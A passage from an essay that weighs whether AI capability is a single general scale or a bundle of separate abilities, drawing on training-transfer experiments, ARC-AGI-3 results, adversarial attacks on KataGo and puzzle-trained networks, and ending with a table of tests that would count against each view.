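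The models' profiles fit this middle position. The oldest models were weak at nearly everything and OpenAI's o1 was strong at nearly everything, so a single scale would rank them well. The models in between had different strengths. Larger models knew more, while models that wrote out their reasoning did better at logic and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. A small reasoning model could therefore beat a large ordinary one at logic but lose to it on social science.

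Other researchers have started to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to pick small sets of test questions, which makes testing cheaper. This is a practical use of profiles, but it doesn't further test whether they beat a single score.

### Whether training in one subject improves others

Training experiments can show whether improving one ability improves the others, which correlations across models cannot. If one ability underlies them all, training a model on mathematics should also raise its scores in distant subjects. If the abilities are separate, the gains should be limited to mathematics and closely related subjects, and other scores may even fall.

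Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is trained to do more of whatever led to correct answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 models that were all good at mathematics and found that only some had carried their gains over to other subjects. Those models differed in many other ways, so controlled experiments are more informative.

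*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training a model on a set of mathematics problems raised its average score on puzzles from 9 to 24 per cent but made it worse at programming. The training did not help even with another kind of mathematics. The model's score on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, fell from 1.05 to 0.04 per cent.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) trained copies of a small model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. All four kinds of training improved the model's mathematics. Science improved somewhat after training in other subjects, but logic and puzzles hardly improved without direct training.

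This lopsided pattern fits poorly with the idea of one general ability, because gains in such an ability should spread in every direction. A likely explanation is that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and practice at any careful reasoning helped it use that knowledge. *REASONING GYM* (2025) attributes part of the rapid early improvement in its experiments to something shallower, which is that models learned the expected format for answers. It also found that training on some algebra tasks improved others by 11.7 per cent, and that the gain for arithmetic was 6.3 per cent. Both views predict this kind of transfer between closely related tasks.

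In the most detailed recent study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Gemma's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, so the two models had different starting points. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not its scores on all the other tasks.

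Cheng and colleagues explain this as a change in how the model tends to solve problems. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.7 different approaches per question, down from 3.2, but about one attempt in eight used an approach that hadn't appeared in the 16 attempts before training.

In their theory, such a change spreads to other problems according to how similar the model represents them as being. Suppose a model writes an equation half the time and tries cases one by one the other half, and training on algebra raises the share of equations to 90 per cent, so the odds of an equation go from 1:1 to 9:1. On a new problem that the model represents as fully similar to the algebra, the odds also rise ninefold. If the similarity is half as strong, they rise by the square root of nine,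 to 3:1, or 75 per cent, and if there is no similarity, they stay the same. The new habit helps when an equation solves the problem and hurts when the problem requires trying cases. Training on mathematics can therefore affect distant subjects, for better or worse, without changing any general ability.

Even within one subject, whether a model has improved can depend on how many attempts it gets. After training, the models were usually more likely to solve a mathematics problem at the first attempt, but they solved fewer problems than before when given 1,024 attempts at each. On a different task, which Qwen had rarely solved, its success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

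These experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, so their results may not hold for the leading systems. Even if training on one subject never improved performance on others, that wouldn't refute a general factor. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies in which people trained at chess, music or memory tasks, and found little or no improvement in unrelated abilities, although those abilities correlate across people. The model experiments are evidence about what causes such correlations. They count against a single ability that developers could raise by working on any one subject, but not against a rough overall ranking of finished models.

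### Whether weaknesses disappear as models improve

If general intelligence is a single scale, a system should fail mainly at hard tasks. An average score doesn't show whether it does, because, as Dhar and colleagues point out, two systems can have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. The single-scale view predicts that failures at easy tasks will become rarer as a model's general level rises, even if nobody works on them. The bundle view predicts that each weakness will last until somebody works on it.

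ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at release scored 0.50 per cent. By July the best score was 30 per cent, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness (the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves to the game).

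A large weakness mostly disappeared within six months while models were improving generally, as the single-scale view predicts. But general improvement seems too slow to explain this alone. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, or 0.28 in six months. On Epoch's curve, a gain of 0.28 would raise a score from 0.50 per cent to 62.7 per cent only if the benchmark had a slope of about 21. At that slope, the best models would go from 10 to 90 per cent in under five months. Some benchmarks may be that steep, and models may have improved faster than Epoch's earlier estimate, but we would also expect a sudden jump if developers had worked on the weakness directly.

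Once a benchmark's format is public, a developer can build thousands of similar games and train a model on them, even if the games in the test stay secret. The developer can also improve the harness, which is the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with another that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of the game. Readers can't tell from the published scores how much of a gain came from this kind of training and software, and how much from a general improvement.

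A better test would use weaknesses that developers don't know about. Researchers could write a few hundred tasks that ordinary people find easy and current models fail, keep the tasks and their format secret, and try them on each new generation of models. If models improved on the secret tasks about as fast as on publicly known weaknesses, something general would be improving. If they improved only on the public ones, developers would be fixing weaknesses one at a time. The researchers would have to run the models where developers couldn't see the questions, so that the tasks stayed secret for later generations.

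### Looking for failures on purpose

Go provides the clearest example of a strong system with a hidden weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, at settings that make KataGo much stronger than any professional.

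The attacker lets KataGo surround some of its stones, then gradually surrounds the ring KataGo has built around them. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. Amateurs can beat it, it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so a single scale cannot rank all four, even though they all play the same game. By Elo's formula, the attacker's 97 per cent score would put it about 600 points above KataGo, and therefore far above the amateurs who beat it.

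One test is whether better training removes KataGo's weakness to the ring, as a defender of the single-scale view could argue it would. KataGo's developers tried this by adding similar positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that repair, repeated training against new attackers, and a neural network of a different design. The repairs gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three versions in most of their games, usually with a variation on the ring.

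As Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued about image classifiers, neither one bizarre failure nor one brilliant result can settle whether a system has high general ability. They suspect that critics who dismiss a system over one absurd mistake are assuming a linear scale of intelligence. But one mistake would justify dismissal only if the scale were exact, because a rough scale allows exceptions.

Their rule would make claims about general ability untestable if applied without limit, because a defender could call every failure a blind spot and a critic could call every success a narrow skill. To avoid this, both sides can agree in advance on a list of tasks and on how many failures would be too many. If a system beat the best humans on 198 of 200 tasks drawn at random from a long list, we could be reasonably confident that it would beat them on at least 96 per cent of the list. That result would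 support a claim that the system beats them on "virtually all" tasks, while more failures than the agreed limit would have counted against it.

Random sampling would probably have missed KataGo's weakness, because ordinary opponents don't play for the ring. Anyone who claims a system is superhuman should therefore specify whether opponents may study it first. A fair contest would also let the system learn between games. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas a professional who kept losing to the same trick would probably work out what was happening. If KataGo could learn from its defeats and still lost, the failure would be stronger evidence against its general skill at Go.

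### Systems that are not language models

If all minds fall on one line, systems with very different designs should rank in roughly the same order whichever tasks we use to compare them. On the bundle view, the order should depend heavily on the tasks. Almost all the evidence so far comes from language models, which are too similar to one another for the results to settle the question.

One exception favours the bundle view. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described a network with seven million parameters, trained on puzzles. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles, and beat several large language models of the time, but it could not hold a conversation or write a program. A ranking based only on puzzle scores would have placed it above models that could do far more.

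A specialized system like this doesn't rule out a rough ranking of general systems, just as a crane doesn't rule out a rough ranking of athletes by strength. A fairer test would use several broad systems with different designs and a set of tasks they could all attempt. Researchers could rank the systems on a random half of the tasks and check whether the order held on the other half. They would also need to vary the training, because design may matter less than what a system learned from. In the Go experiments, the new network was trained much like KataGo and still had the old weakness.

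Comparing such systems beyond the human level requires difficulty ratings for tasks that no human can do. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of scales, from 5 to 10 and above, for questions that already rate "5 or more". This would keep the old ratings valid, but the person or machine applying the new scales would have to understand the questions well enough to rate them.

Dhar and colleagues base difficulty on the resources a task requires rather than on human results, but those resources depend on the solver. A person can recognise a friend's face with almost no effort but needs several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, while a pocket calculator can do only the multiplication.

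Another approach is to build tasks that get harder in a known way, such as delivery routes with more stops or calculations with more steps, each depending on the last. An examiner can order the tasks within each family without solving them, but this doesn't establish whether a route with 1,000 stops is harder than a calculation with 50 steps. Hernández-Orallo's measure in bits can compare different rules for continuing a sequence, but it relies on one reference machine.

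Researchers can test whether different solvers find the same tasks hard, without first deciding on the right method for measuring difficulty. If the order of difficulty were roughly the same for several kinds of machine, and for people where they can take part, difficulty would depend mostly on the task, as a single scale requires. If the order were different for each design, the systems could not be placed on a single scale.

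### Results that would embarrass each view

| Test | Would embarrass the single-scale view | Would embarrass the bundle view |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | On new kinds of task, a profile stays well ahead of a carefully measured single difficulty, including for the strongest models | One score and one difficulty predict new kinds of task as well as any profile does |
| Training | Training in one subject usually leaves distant subjects unchanged or worse, even in large models | Training in any one subject improves distant ones about as much as training in those subjects would |
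| Secret weaknesses | They stay open through several generations while overall scores rise | They close as fast as the public ones |
| Attacks | Most superhuman systems keep losing to weak opponents, even when they can learn between games | New attacks become rare as systems improve, without specific repairs |
| Other designs | Broad systems change places when the tasks change | The order holds across designs and tasks, and the systems agree on which tasks are hard |

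The training results in the first column would count against the idea that a single cause lies behind the scale, but someone who wants only a rough ranking could accept them.

Some of the most publicized results would fit both views. A new record on a public benchmark might come from general improvement or from work on that benchmark, and a brilliant system could make an absurd mistake under either view. The secret list of easy tasks would be more informative, and researchers could start on it with today's models.
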